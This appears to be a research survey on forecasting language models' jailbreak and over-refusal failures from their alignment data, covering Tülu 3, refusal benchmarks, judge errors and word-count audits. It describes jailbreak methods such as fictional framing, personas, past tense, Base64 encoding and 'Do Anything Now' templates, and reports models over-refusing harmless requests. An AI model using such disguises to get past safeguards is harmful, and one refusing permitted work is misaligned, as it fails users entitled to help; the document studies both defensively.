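# Predicting a language model's safety failures from its alignment data

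## Alignment data, safety failures, and what counts as predicting one

Alignment data are the examples developers use, after a language model's initial training, to teach it what to help with and what to refuse. Models trained on such data sometimes help with a harmful request because the user worded it cleverly, and sometimes refuse a harmless one. Developers mostly discover these failures by testing the finished model. But the data exist before the finished model does, so in principle someone could read them first and predict which requests the model will handle wrongly. How well that works depends partly on what counts as a prediction.

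### From base model to assistant

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but is not deliberately taught when to decline a request until post-training. Few developers publish their post-training data, so several studies on this question rely on one open recipe, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). *Tülu 3* released the data, code and weights for a family of assistants built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models.

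Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. It trains the model on prompts paired with example responses, making those responses more probable. In the simplest safety example, a request for how to steal credit-card data is paired with a refusal. Safety sets also pair disguised harmful requests with refusals, and harmless requests that look harmful with helpful answers. *WildGuard* (2024), a widely used collection, has 86,759 training items that cover direct and disguised prompts, both harmful and benign, with refusals and compliant answers. The refusals a model learns to imitate often come from another model. For example, the Tülu 3 team took 50,000 prompts from *WildGuard* and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write new responses.

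Next comes training on preference pairs, each of which has one prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from a measure of how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$g(y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability under the model in training, and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO then maximizes the average, over all pairs, of

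$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(\text{chosen}) - g(\text{rejected})\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the comparison. The expression grows when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. (Tülu 3 uses a variant that divides each $g$ by the length of the response.)

In a textbook safety pair, the prompt is harmful, the refusal is chosen and the compliant answer is rejected. Real pairs can differ. For Tülu 3, several models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen response. GPT-4o did not rate harmlessness, so the procedure does not guarantee that the chosen response to a harmful prompt is a refusal.

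Three safety sets supply 110,983 of the 939,344 prompts in the Tülu 3 SFT mixture, just under 12%. About 36% of the prompts teach mathematics, 15% coding and 12% general chat. When Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter model without the safety sets, its average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills hardly changed. The tests also reward answering harmless prompts, which accounts for some of the remaining score, but a model that never refused would score far below 74.7. Some refusals must therefore come from pretraining or from data not labeled as safety data.

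The same problem occurs in preference data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used a related mix of 378,301 preference pairs in which no source has a safety label. They found that 14,534 of the pairs reuse a safety prompt from SFT word for word, and anyone who inspects only the files marked "safety" would miss them.

Safety scores also depend on the training stage. The 8B model's safety average was 93.1 after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after a last round of reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction-following. Its score on one set of jailbreak prompts fell from 88.3 to 69.7 to 62.0 over the same three stages. A forecast based only on the SFT data therefore applies, strictly, to an intermediate model.

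### Jailbreaks and over-refusal

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) presents a test that follows this definition closely. It takes 100 harmful requests that draw an explicit refusal when asked plainly and disguises each one in nine published ways, including a fictional story, an assigned persona, a question in the past tense and an encoding. Other test sets mix plain and disguised requests, most often drawn from HarmBench, which covers areas such as cybercrime, weapons and harassment. The Tülu 3 team used 321 HarmBench prompts unchanged and another 300 that insert HarmBench requests into "Do Anything Now" templates, which tell the model to play a character without rules. Results are usually reported as the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts to which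 a model gives a harmful answer.

Predicting a test result is trivial if the test prompts have leaked into the training data. Lambert and colleagues removed training prompts that shared long word sequences with their tests. But two of their six safety tests come from the same projects as the safety training data, and they held back no safety test until development was finished. Their scores probably overstate how safely the model responds to unfamiliar attacks.

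Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. The classic test is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 safe questions of ten types, all using words that also appear in unsafe questions ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). It also has 200 unsafe questions for contrast, so that a model cannot do well by answering everything. For example, a question about killing a Python process is safe, but one about killing a person is unsafe. Three of the authors labelled the responses by hand. They counted partial refusals separately, because a model may scold the user about "killing time" and then suggest ways to pass it. Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%.

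XSTest is easy for newer models, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) uses 80,000 automatically generated borderline prompts. A lightly restricted model wrote toxic requests and rewrote each into harmless versions, and three other models voted on which versions were safe. A hard subset keeps about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models refused, and another 600 toxic prompts identify models that answer indiscriminately. The vote passes 16% of toxic prompts as safe, so if a tenth of the rewritten prompts are toxic, about 1.8% of the accepted ones are too. That share is likely higher in the hard subset, because selecting prompts that several models refused also selects toxic prompts that the vote missed.

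Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.89). A claim that a dataset prevents jailbreaks is therefore of little use without the over-refusal rate of the models trained on it.

### Judges and their errors

Researchers usually use another language model, called a judge, to decide whether thousands of answers were refusals, but judges disagree widely. Bin Safi had eight judges label the same 900 answers as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, and the share labelled as anything other than refusal ranged from 38.4% to 61.4%. These two shares measure different things, because an answer that drifts into a harmless story counts as not refusing but doesn't count as complying. One small judge labelled none of a second batch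 of 900 answers as compliant, yet agreed with the reference judge on 78% of them because most were obvious refusals.

Judges can also flag harmless answers as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from the Technical University of Munich and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, collected 6,642 human labels on answers from models under attack. On a balanced selection, four established safety judges did only slightly better than guessing on average. The researchers then multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, this moved the Best-of-N attack from first place to last. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 variations per request, which gives a judge many chances to wrongly flag an answer as harmful. People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, so the near-chance accuracy applies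 to those answers rather than to all answers, and the calculation leaves out harmful answers that the initial judge missed.

WildGuard's judge, which also produced the Tülu 3 safety scores, has a similar weakness. For Chang and colleagues' small models, it estimated an average non-refusal rate of 0.528 on jailbreak prompts, which a check against human labels lowered to 0.278.

For prediction from data, the worst judge errors are those that depend on the form of the prompt. Bin Safi's reference judge found 26 compliant answers to prompts with a fictional frame, and two of the small judges labelled none of those 26 as compliant. A researcher who relied on either small judge could conclude that the safety data protect a model against fictional framing, when in fact the judge had failed to detect the harm.

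### Four grades of evidence

The weakest evidence is an explanation offered after the failure. Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react too strongly to certain words, based on which questions the models refused. This is a useful hypothesis, but almost any failure can be given a plausible explanation, and for a closed model no outsider can check it against the data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write an ordinary function called "purchaseVoucher". The financial vocabulary looked like the trigger, but outsiders can't confirm that it was.

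A statistical link between data and failure is better. For example, someone might count how often a feature occurs with refusal in the training set and find that prompts with the feature fail more often. Murray and colleagues built a related tool that starts from a failure of the finished Tülu 3 model and looks for related patterns in its SFT data. But a mixture this large contains so many patterns that a search starting from a failure will tend to find one that fits, and it does not count the equally strong patterns that caused no failure. Two features that usually occur together are also hard to separate by counting.

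Editing the data and retraining the model tests whether the data caused a failure. Murray and colleagues ran such experiments for some of the failures they traced, and removing the safety sets from Tülu 3 is the same kind of test on a larger scale. Removing 110,983 prompts at once shows that they matter as a group, but not which of them are responsible for the effect, and the result could differ for another base model or data mixture. Detecting small effects takes several retrainings, because two runs on identical data also differ somewhat.

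Of the four, only a forecast fixed before training cannot be adjusted to fit the result. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) define the forecasting task in *Alignment Forecasting*. The forecaster receives a target model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode, and returns a probability that training will increase the failure by a statistically significant amount, beyond the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in that model. In their benchmark, the training runs had already taken place, and the forecaster was tested on models and datasets held out from its own training. The failure modes are forms of misalignment such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), measured with multiple-choice questions, so success on the benchmark may not carry over to jailbreaks or over-refusal.

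A developer deciding whether to train on a dataset needs a forecast, while one who wants to repair it needs to know what causes the failure, which a retraining experiment can identify. The experiment can even find a cause that nobody would have thought to look for in advance. A forecaster can be right without knowing the cause, for example because it has learned that certain failures are common whatever the data.

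### What the prediction is about

A prediction that a model will over-refuse could be about how often it fails, which kinds of prompt it fails on, or which exact prompts it fails on. Llama 2's overall rate of full refusal on XSTest was 38%, but it fully refused 24 of 25 questions that placed violence in a safe setting such as a video game, and only 3 of 25 about public facts such as a politician's office address. Its responses to individual prompts followed even less of a pattern. Without its system prompt, the model explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft but declined to help someone beat their partner at checkers. A count of violent words would probably have ranked the Minecraft prompt as more likely to be refused.

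Evidence about whether one aspect of a model's safety failures can be predicted does not settle whether another can. For example, Chang and colleagues found that pretraining data affect how often small models break more than which exact prompts break them.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate datasets, and 20 of them would cause some failure if used for training. The base rate is 20%. A forecaster who answers "no failure" every time is 80% accurate but finds none of the 20 datasets that would cause the failure.

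Better measures use the probabilities themselves. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for failure, 0 for none), so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly picked failing dataset gets a higher probability than a randomly picked harmless one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration means that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about 60% of the datasets given a 60% probability of failure should fail.

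Suppose a forecaster reads the data. It assigns a 60% chance of failure to 20 datasets, of which 12 fail, and a 10% chance to the other 80, of which 8 fail.

| Invented forecaster | Accuracy | Failures found | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 80% | 0 of 20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Always 20% (the base rate) | 80% | 0 of 20 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Reads the data | 84% | 12 of 20 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

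For accuracy and the count of failures found, any forecast above 50% counts as a "yes". Reading the data raised accuracy by only four points, even though it caught most of the failures. The forecaster that always gives 20% is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between datasets. AUROC doesn't measure calibration. If the third forecaster halved its probabilities to 30% and 5%, its AUROC would stay at 0.75, but its Brier score would worsen to 0.14 and none of its forecasts would count as a "yes".

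Real tests have the same problem. About 22% of Chen and colleagues' test cases are failures, so always answering "no" scores about 78%. They report accuracy on a resampled set with equal numbers of failures and non-failures. The imbalance can be even greater when predicting responses to exact prompts. The 8B Tülu 3 model was judged to have refused 98.4% of HarmBench prompts after SFT, so someone could predict "refuses" every time without opening the dataset and be wrong on about five of the 321 prompts.

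## Over-refusal: words and phrasings that the data tie to refusal

The simplest way to predict over-refusals is to label each response in the training data as a refusal or not, then check whether prompts with some feature, such as the word "kill", are refused more often than prompts in general. If nearly every training prompt containing "kill" is refused, the model may learn to refuse any prompt with that word, even a question about killing weeds.

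### Counting refusals

Marking which responses are refusals is fairly easy, but searching for stock phrases is unreliable. Röttger and colleagues found that a search for phrases like "I'm sorry" wrongly marked an answer as a refusal because it began by expressing sympathy about a hamster's death.

The auditor then needs a measure of association. Let $P(R)$ be the share of all training prompts that have a refusal, and $P(R \mid f)$ the share among prompts with feature $f$. Lift is the ratio of the two:

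$$\text{lift}(f) = \frac{P(R \mid f)}{P(R)}$$

A lift of 1 means that prompts with the feature have refusals no more often than average. Log-odds compare prompts that have the feature with prompts that don't. Suppose that, among prompts with the feature, $a$ have refusals and $b$ have answers, and that $c$ and $d$ are the same two numbers for prompts without it. The smoothed log-odds (strictly, the log of an odds ratio) are

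$$\log\frac{a+0.5}{b+0.5} - \log\frac{c+0.5}{d+0.5}$$

The added halves are the smoothing. They keep the result finite when a feature occurs only with refusals or only with answers.

In an invented dataset of 10,000 prompts, 1,000 have refusals. "Kill" occurs in 120 prompts, and 90 of those have refusals. The refusal rate for "kill" is 75%, against 10% overall, a lift of 7.5. Prompts with the word have $a=90$ refusals and $b=30$ non-refusals, and prompts without it have $c=910$ refusals and $d=8{,}970$ non-refusals. The log-odds ratio is about 3.4, so the odds of refusal are about 30 times as high with the word as without it.

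| Invented feature | Prompts | Refusals | Lift | Smoothed log-odds | Log-odds divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kill" | 120 | 90 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 15.9 |
| "tarantula" | 2 | 2 | 10 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| "can you help me" | 600 | 300 | 5 | 2.5 | 27.8 |

"Tarantula" scores higher than "kill" on both lift and log-odds, though it occurs in only two prompts. Dividing the log-odds by their standard error, which is the square root of the sum of $1/(a+0.5)$ and the three similar terms, ranks it last. Rare words can still seem tied to refusal by chance. At a 10% refusal rate, a word that occurs in two prompts has a 1% chance that both were refused by luck, so if 10,000 words occur in exactly two prompts each, about 100 of them will appear only in refused prompts, as "tarantula" does.

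"Can you help me" has the strongest statistical link to refusal of the three, although the phrase is harmless. Suppose that 300 prompts with the phrase are harmful and refused, and the other 300 are harmless and answered. The phrase is then confounded with harm, and the link disappears if the auditor compares only harmless prompts with each other. The phrase could still cause over-refusal, because the model trains without harm labels. It could learn to refuse harmful requests, requests with the phrase, or some mixture, and the counts are consistent with all of these.

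An auditor can overestimate or underestimate how strongly the data tie a word to refusal, depending on which files they count. Suppose the safety files contain 90 prompts with the word "kill", all refused, and other files contain 30 that are answered. An auditor who opened only the safety files would find a refusal rate of 100%, but the rate across the whole mixture is 75%. If a coding dataset then adds 270 answered prompts about killing computer processes, the overall rate drops to 23%, but it is still 75% outside programming. Whether the coding examples make the model less likely to refuse a question about killing weeds depends on how the model generalizes.

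Text-search tools make these checks easier. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and an n-gram counter applies the formulas to every phrase up to some length, so it can find "can you help me" without anyone suspecting it first. A corpus-search tool returns every training example that contains a given string. If it also shows the source dataset, the auditor can look for confounding and for balancing examples. Both tools match exact wording, and there are far more phrases than words, so an n-gram count also produces more accidental links. (The same counting works on preference pairs, with concepts in place of words.)

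A case from Tülu 3 shows why rare phrases are hard to handle. Murray and colleagues noticed that the model refused various harmless questions about the iPhone 13. A search of its SFT data turned up several examples of refusals to give technical details of that phone. The examples were apparently meant to teach the model to protect confidential information, but it learned to refuse questions that mention the phone. An auditor who discards rare phrases would probably miss these few examples among more than 900,000 prompts, but keeping rare phrases means reading through a very long list of coincidental links to refusal.

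### What was known by 2024

Before researchers could count words in safety data, they suspected that particular words led models to refuse. Röttger and colleagues guessed that words like "killing" had occurred mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety data, but Meta had not published those data.

In another early study, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and responses, plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, mostly refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples was enough to make the models' answers much less harmful. With 2,000, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave over-cautious responses to more than half of 50 safe XSTest questions. The researchers speculated that the safety data contained too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

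In this experiment, lift would have fallen even as the model came to refuse many more harmless prompts. Suppose every safety example is a refusal, no Alpaca example is, and some word occurs only in safety prompts. With 100 safety examples, the overall refusal rate is 0.5% and the word's lift is 201. With 2,000, the overall rate is 9% and the lift is only 11. Lift can rank features within one dataset, but it's a poor predictor of which of two datasets will cause more over-refusal.

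Meta ran a larger experiment of the same kind for *Llama 2* (2023), with about 900,000 helpfulness examples and up to 100,000 safety examples. False refusals rose with the amount of safety data, but even with the full set they affected only about 0.05% of the prompts in Meta's helpfulness tests. They were much more common on 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The team noted that the model had trouble with words that often occur in unsafe text, such as "bomb". A correct prediction about alarming words can therefore apply to very few of the requests people make.

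For the next generation, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta collected borderline prompts to teach the model to answer them helpfully. It also found that 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger proportion of safety data than 70-billion-parameter models to be about equally safe. The same refusal counts can therefore have different effects on different models.

By 2024, a developer could predict that adding refusals to the alignment data without also adding similar-looking harmless prompts would increase over-refusal, mainly on prompts with alarming words. That prediction doesn't cover less obvious cases, such as prompts that mention the iPhone 13.

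### Tracing Tülu 3's failures to its data

The Tülu 3 data are public, so Murray and colleagues could do the check that was impossible for Llama 2. They built one tool to find failures in a finished model and another to trace those failures to the SFT data.

The first, SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures), starts from a written description of a failure, such as refusing a harmless request, and a pool of attributes. The attributes are short descriptions of prompts, such as "The query is in Russian", that a language model extracted from the Tülu 3 data. In each round, SURF draws up to five attributes for each of about 360 new prompts, which a language model writes to fit them. The target model answers, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and weights each attribute by the total score of the kept prompts that have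 it, so the next round draws more often on attributes that have already produced failures. A typical run has 15 parallel searches of up to 20 rounds each.

When the researchers searched for refusals of harmless requests, all 75 final outputs were failures for each of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini. The share was 97% for Tülu 3, 13% for Gemini 3 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These percentages don't measure everyday failure rates, because SURF keeps the worst answers it finds. A model that rarely refuses ordinary requests could still reach 100% if the search found 75 failures. The failures it finds are fairly stable, though. Murray and colleagues reworded the top prompts from nine searches and sampled 100 responses to each version, and the average failure rate was still in the tens of percent in most of the searches. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts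 made the Claude models fail much less often.

The second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), takes one failing prompt and its response. Beforehand, a language model describes every training prompt with ten attributes and every training response with ten more, and TURF sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters of similar meaning. It then works in four steps:

1. Identify what is wrong with the response. One language model lists ten attributes of the response without knowing which failure is at issue, and a second picks those most responsible for it.
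2. Retrieve the 1,000 response attributes in the training data that are most similar to the one picked.
3. Look up the prompts that those responses belong to, and count how often each cluster of prompt attributes occurs among them.
4. Compare these counts with the failing prompt's own attributes. The attribute whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

Lift also equals the share of refusals that have the feature, divided by the share of all prompts that have it. The count in TURF's third step estimates something like the first share, but TURF does not divide by the second. A very common attribute can therefore rank first without any special connection to the failure, so TURF's answers need a further check.

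A plain word search provides that check for one failure. Tülu 3 sometimes answers a question about language with unrequested code if the question uses formal words. TURF's suspected trigger was "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with 831 hits out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset, CodeAlpaca. Someone could have found this before training by counting words in each source. But many other words must also be concentrated in one dataset, and there was little reason to pick this one before the failure appeared.

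The best-tested case, which is closer to refusal, comes from CoCoNot, one of Tülu 3's safety datasets. Its roughly 11,000 prompts teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of them ask about inventions that the named person didn't make, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response denies the premise. The trained model also denies true premises, and says that Benjamin Franklin didn't invent the lightning rod when asked for the date.

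Murray and colleagues then trained models on varying numbers of these denials and of added questions about real inventions, paired with correct answers. Removing denials or adding correct answers made the models less likely to deny real inventions. All the models still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. Leaving the whole CoCoNot dataset out of the rest of the mixture reduced the wrong denials further, which suggests that its examples on other subjects had also contributed.

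This is good evidence that the data caused the failure. An auditor might have found the pattern in advance with a phrase counter, since "When did ... invent" has a fixed form, but only if they had thought to count denials. Counting ordinary refusals would not have revealed it, because "James Watt did not invent the airplane" contains no refusal.

### Harmless parts of harmful prompts

Harmful prompts share ordinary phrases and topics with harmless ones, as well as alarming words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video. Most of the request is harmless, including "Can you help me" and the idea of making a video, but safety training pairs the whole prompt with a refusal. The paper calls these harmless features refusal triggers.

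To extract the triggers, GPT-4o listed the harmless events in each harmful training prompt, then rewrote the prompt to keep those events and remove the harm. For example, a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. If GPT-4o would not answer the new version, the extraction was repeated. The procedure needs only the training prompts, so a developer could use it before training to list prompts at risk of over-refusal.

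Xue and colleagues tested such prompts on a version of Llama 3 that had already been modified to remove its refusals. It refused 3.6% of them before safety training and 71.4% afterwards, in a run that weighted the refusal data at 0.2 and harmless data at 0.8. It refused 70.6% of paraphrases that kept every event and object, 64.3% when GPT-4o could drop one element, and 45.4% when GPT-4o could drop any number.

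The drop from 71.4% to 45.4% is more informative than the 71.4% itself. In another experiment, the researchers trained the same model on refusals and about 22,000 Alpaca examples, and it then refused 57% of ordinary user requests and 96% of grade-school math problems. A model like that will refuse many prompts in most harmless sets, whatever their source. The drop suggests that closeness to the training prompts matters, but it doesn't show whether similar meaning or shared words cause the refusals, since a paraphrase about the filing cabinet still mentions a filing cabinet, an office and documents.

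They also measured closeness inside a model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on refusals alone, gave it ordinary requests, and recorded its activations at the end of each request, from the 15th layer upward. For each request, they found the 5 to 20 triggers with the most similar activations. On average, requests that the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than requests it answered. If the activations come from the fine-tuned model, as the description implies, the test is partly circular, since the model may represent two prompts similarly because it is about to refuse both. Forecasting refusals would require activations from before the fine-tuning.

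The proposed remedy is to pair the triggers with helpful answers and train on those instead of Alpaca. For the modified Llama 3, 248 such examples led to far fewer needless refusals than the 22,000 general ones. Refusals of ordinary requests fell from 57% to 21%, of math problems from 96% to 1%, and of the hard OR-Bench prompts from nearly 100% to 59%. Attack success rose slightly on all three harmful test sets. On one it rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, compared with 86% before any safety training. The comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because a model that refuses nearly all math problems is an unusually weak baseline. Bianchi and colleagues also mixed refusals with Alpaca and saw no general loss of ability. On all five tests of harmless prompts, the model still refused more often than it had before safety training.

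When the researchers built the harmless set from the more distant rewrites, refusals of ordinary requests rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%. A few answered prompts that closely match the harmful ones seem to prevent more over-refusal than thousands of unrelated ones, so a single refusal rate for the whole mixture can badly mislead anyone counting balancing examples.

### How refusal spreads to similar prompts

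Models may over-refuse because they treat toxic prompts and harmless look-alikes as nearly the same thing. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals. As training went on, the models refused both kinds of prompt more often.

Their account starts from how training changes a model. Let $z(x)$ be the scores that the model gives to every possible first token of its response to prompt $x$ (a token is a word or part of one). The gradient $\nabla_\theta z(x)$ records how those scores would change if each of the model's parameters $\theta$ changed slightly. For a training prompt $x$ and some other prompt $x'$, the product

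$$K(x', x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\, \nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}$$

is large when the two responses depend on the same parameters in similar ways. One training step that makes refusal more likely for $x$ then also changes the response to $x'$, roughly in proportion to $K$. (Influence functions, which estimate the effect of single training examples, use similar gradient products.)

Lu and colleagues calculated the average size of $K$ for 25 toxic prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The average between toxic prompts and look-alikes was high and stayed about the same throughout training. But both sets came from XSTest, whose unsafe questions are minimal edits of its safe ones, so some of the similarity comes from how the test was written. The size of $K$ also measures the strength of the effect but not its direction, so a large value does not by itself mean more refusals.

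Their intervention is stronger evidence. Before safety training, they trained each base model to give toxic prompts and harmless look-alikes different activations in a middle layer, using 500 toxic prompts and the 250 safe XSTest questions. They then ran the usual safety training with the same refusals as before. On OR-Bench, which was not part of the training, the share of harmless prompts answered rose from 34% to 71% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59% to 85% for Llama 3 8B. Average safety fell by only one or two percentage points, though a judge somewhat preferred the original models' general answers. When the researchers instead added the XSTest questions to the fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B reached 53% and Llama 3 8B stayed at 59%.

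These models learned from identical refusals but differed widely in over-refusal, so the refusal counts could not have predicted the difference. Similarity in the base model might have predicted it, because a developer can calculate that similarity before any safety training. However, Lu and colleagues compared averages for groups of prompts and did not use $K$ to rank individual prompts by risk of refusal.

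### How much the counts predicted

Researchers found most of the specific triggers in this literature after a model had failed. Murray and colleagues say they "look backwards from behaviors" and present this as a complement to searching the data for correlations first.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, come closest to a forward test of word counts. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 harmful prompts, and divided each response to a harmful prompt into a refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and the reasons for it. In one experiment, they made five versions of the data, one for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". Each version had refusals only on the harmful prompts that contained its word, about 51 of them, and gave reasons without a refusal on the rest. They then gave each model 50 new harmless prompts per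 word.

For each of the five words, the model whose data tied that word to refusal answered the fewest harmless prompts containing it. If the refusals had no effect, this would happen for all five words about once in 3,000 tries. Compared with a model trained on reasons alone, the share answered fell from 88% to 72% for "shoot", from 64% to 52% for "steal", from 80% to 70% for "drug" and from 82% to 76% for "kill". For "money" it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in each of the four models whose data tied a different word to refusal, so only six points of the 24-point drop are specific to "money".

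The counts predicted which word would show a drop, at least when the researchers had planted the pattern themselves and kept everything else fixed. They did not predict the size of the drop, which ranged from 6 to 24 points even though each word had about the same number of refusals. With 50 prompts per word, the 6-point drop for "kill" amounts to three prompts.

Another of their experiments shows how much the counts leave out. Kim and Kim kept the same 256 harmful prompts and changed only the form of the responses. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with partial refusals of safe prompts counted as refusals:

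| Response to each harmful training prompt | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Harmful MaliciousInstruct prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 4% |
| One of 15 refusals, then reasons | 55% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% |

An auditor who marks refusals by meaning would get identical counts for all four datasets, because every response is a refusal. One who searches for stock phrases would find no refusals in either the "Thank you" version or the reasons-only version. Neither method would predict the 27-point difference between those two versions. A fixed opening seems to make over-refusal worse even when it is friendly, so an audit should record how repetitive the responses are as well as which prompts have refusals.

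All of these experiments used models with little or no further training. Murray and colleagues tracked three habits that the 8B Tülu 3 model had learned from its SFT data, to see how they changed during DPO and the final reinforcement learning. The habits sometimes grew and sometimes shrank but generally persisted, and the researchers found no simple way to predict the changes. Counts from the SFT data are therefore better evidence of which habits to test for in a released model than of how often users will encounter them.

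## Jailbreaks: prompt forms, languages and topics missing from the safety data

Jailbreaks may result from gaps in the safety data, whereas over-refusal often results from something the data contain, such as a word that occurs mostly with refusals. The coverage hypothesis is that a model fails to refuse harmful requests when it is able to answer them but its safety data contain few similar requests. If this is right, a developer could list the languages, prompt formats and topics that the model handles well, cross off those that the safety data cover, and expect jailbreaks among the rest.

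### Mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the idea of "mismatched generalization". Pretraining data is larger and more varied than safety training data, so a model gains abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. The paper's clearest example is Base64, a common encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. Large models learn to read Base64 during pretraining, but safety data probably contains few requests written in it.

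Wei and colleagues tested the encoding on 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests when asked plainly and 34% when both the request and the answer were encoded. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, answered 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its responses were unclear, mostly because it could not read the encoding. The weakness appeared only once a model could read the encoding, so they argued that making models larger would not fix the problem and might make it worse.

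This evidence is indirect because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their safety data, so outsiders could not check whether encoded requests were missing. Encoding only the request worked on 9% of the prompts, so much of the effect came from also asking for an encoded answer. An audit of coverage would have to count the forms of responses as well as prompts.

Wei and colleagues attributed other jailbreaks to what they called competing objectives. These prompts combine a harmful request with instructions that make a refusal hard to write. They can be in plain English and on a familiar topic, so a list of missing topics and languages would not include them. A developer can add examples of such prompts to the safety data. Anthropic seems to have done this for role play, and Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the tests, along with a harmless request in the same role-play frame.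 But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks still worked.

Researchers still use the explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies jailbreaks by the domains that a model's training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training overfits to the patterns in its limited data.

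### Measuring coverage

The most direct measure is a table. An auditor labels each safety example by topic, language and format, then counts the examples in each combination. The counts alone are not enough, because an empty cell does no harm if the model cannot understand such prompts. The auditor can estimate ability by giving the base model harmless requests in the same form and recording the share $c$ that it answers properly. One simple score for a cell with $n$ safety examples is

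$$\text{risk} = c \times \frac{100}{100+n}$$

The number 100 is arbitrary. It means that the first hundred examples halve the risk. Here is the score for an invented dataset, with the predicted weak points in order:

| Topic | Language | Format | Safety examples | Ability | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Swahili | Plain | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fraud | English | Past tense | 25 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
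| Fraud | Swahili | Plain | 60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Fraud | English | Encoded | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Weapons | English | Plain | 1,900 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Fraud | English | Plain | 4,900 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The safety data contains no examples of encoded requests and 60 of fraud requests in Swahili. Encoded requests still rank lower because this model often cannot read the encoding. If the next version can read it 95% of the time, encoded requests will move to the top of the list, even if the safety data stays the same.

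The score's main problem is that it treats every cell separately. If half of the English examples also protect the same topic in Swahili, weapons in Swahili has the equivalent of 950 examples, its score drops from 0.80 to 0.08, and past-tense fraud becomes the top prediction. The ranking therefore depends on how far refusals transfer between cells, which the counts don't measure. Another problem is the number of cells. Thirteen topics, ten languages and ten formats make 1,300 cells, so 50,000 examples spread evenly would give each cell about 38.

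Measuring distance avoids the need to choose categories. The auditor uses a model to turn each prompt $x$ into a vector $e(x)$, then finds the nearest safety example $s$:

$$d(x) = \min_{s}\,\big[\,1 - \cos\big(e(x), e(s)\big)\big]$$

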